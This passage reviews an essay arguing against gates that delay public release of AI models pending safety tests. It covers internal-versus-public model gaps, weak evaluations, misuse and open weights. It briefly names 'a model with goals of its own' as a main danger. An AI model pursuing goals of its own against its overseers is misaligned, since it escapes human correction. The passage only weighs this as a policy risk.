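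A gate could widen the gap between the models a developer uses internally and those available to the public. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and starts using it internally at once. If a gate holds each model for six months, the public is always two models behind, even though every model eventually comes out. The essay cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026, and had still not released to the public four months later. It also cites the US government's use of export controls to delay Claude Fable, a stronger measure than its request to OpenAI.

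Current tests are weak, which strengthens this case. Drug trials justify some delay because they separate useful drugs from useless ones. If AI tests cannot separate safe models from dangerous ones, requiring them before deployment delays both equally, and people lose the benefits of the safe models for nothing.

The essay acknowledges that public release speeds up AI research at rival companies and may increase misuse in the short term. It presents its conclusions as tentative, and its recommendation against delaying release applies only if development and internal use continue as before. The argument is persuasive against a gate on release alone, particularly when the main danger is a model with goals of its own, but it doesn't apply to a gate on training or internal use.

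This argument is also less convincing when the main danger is misuse, because outsiders can't use a model in an attack if only its developer has access. Giving selected defenders early access would keep part of the benefit of release, but most of it would be lost, according to the essay. Releasing a model to learn how it behaves is hardest to defend for open weights, because the developer can't undo a mistake.
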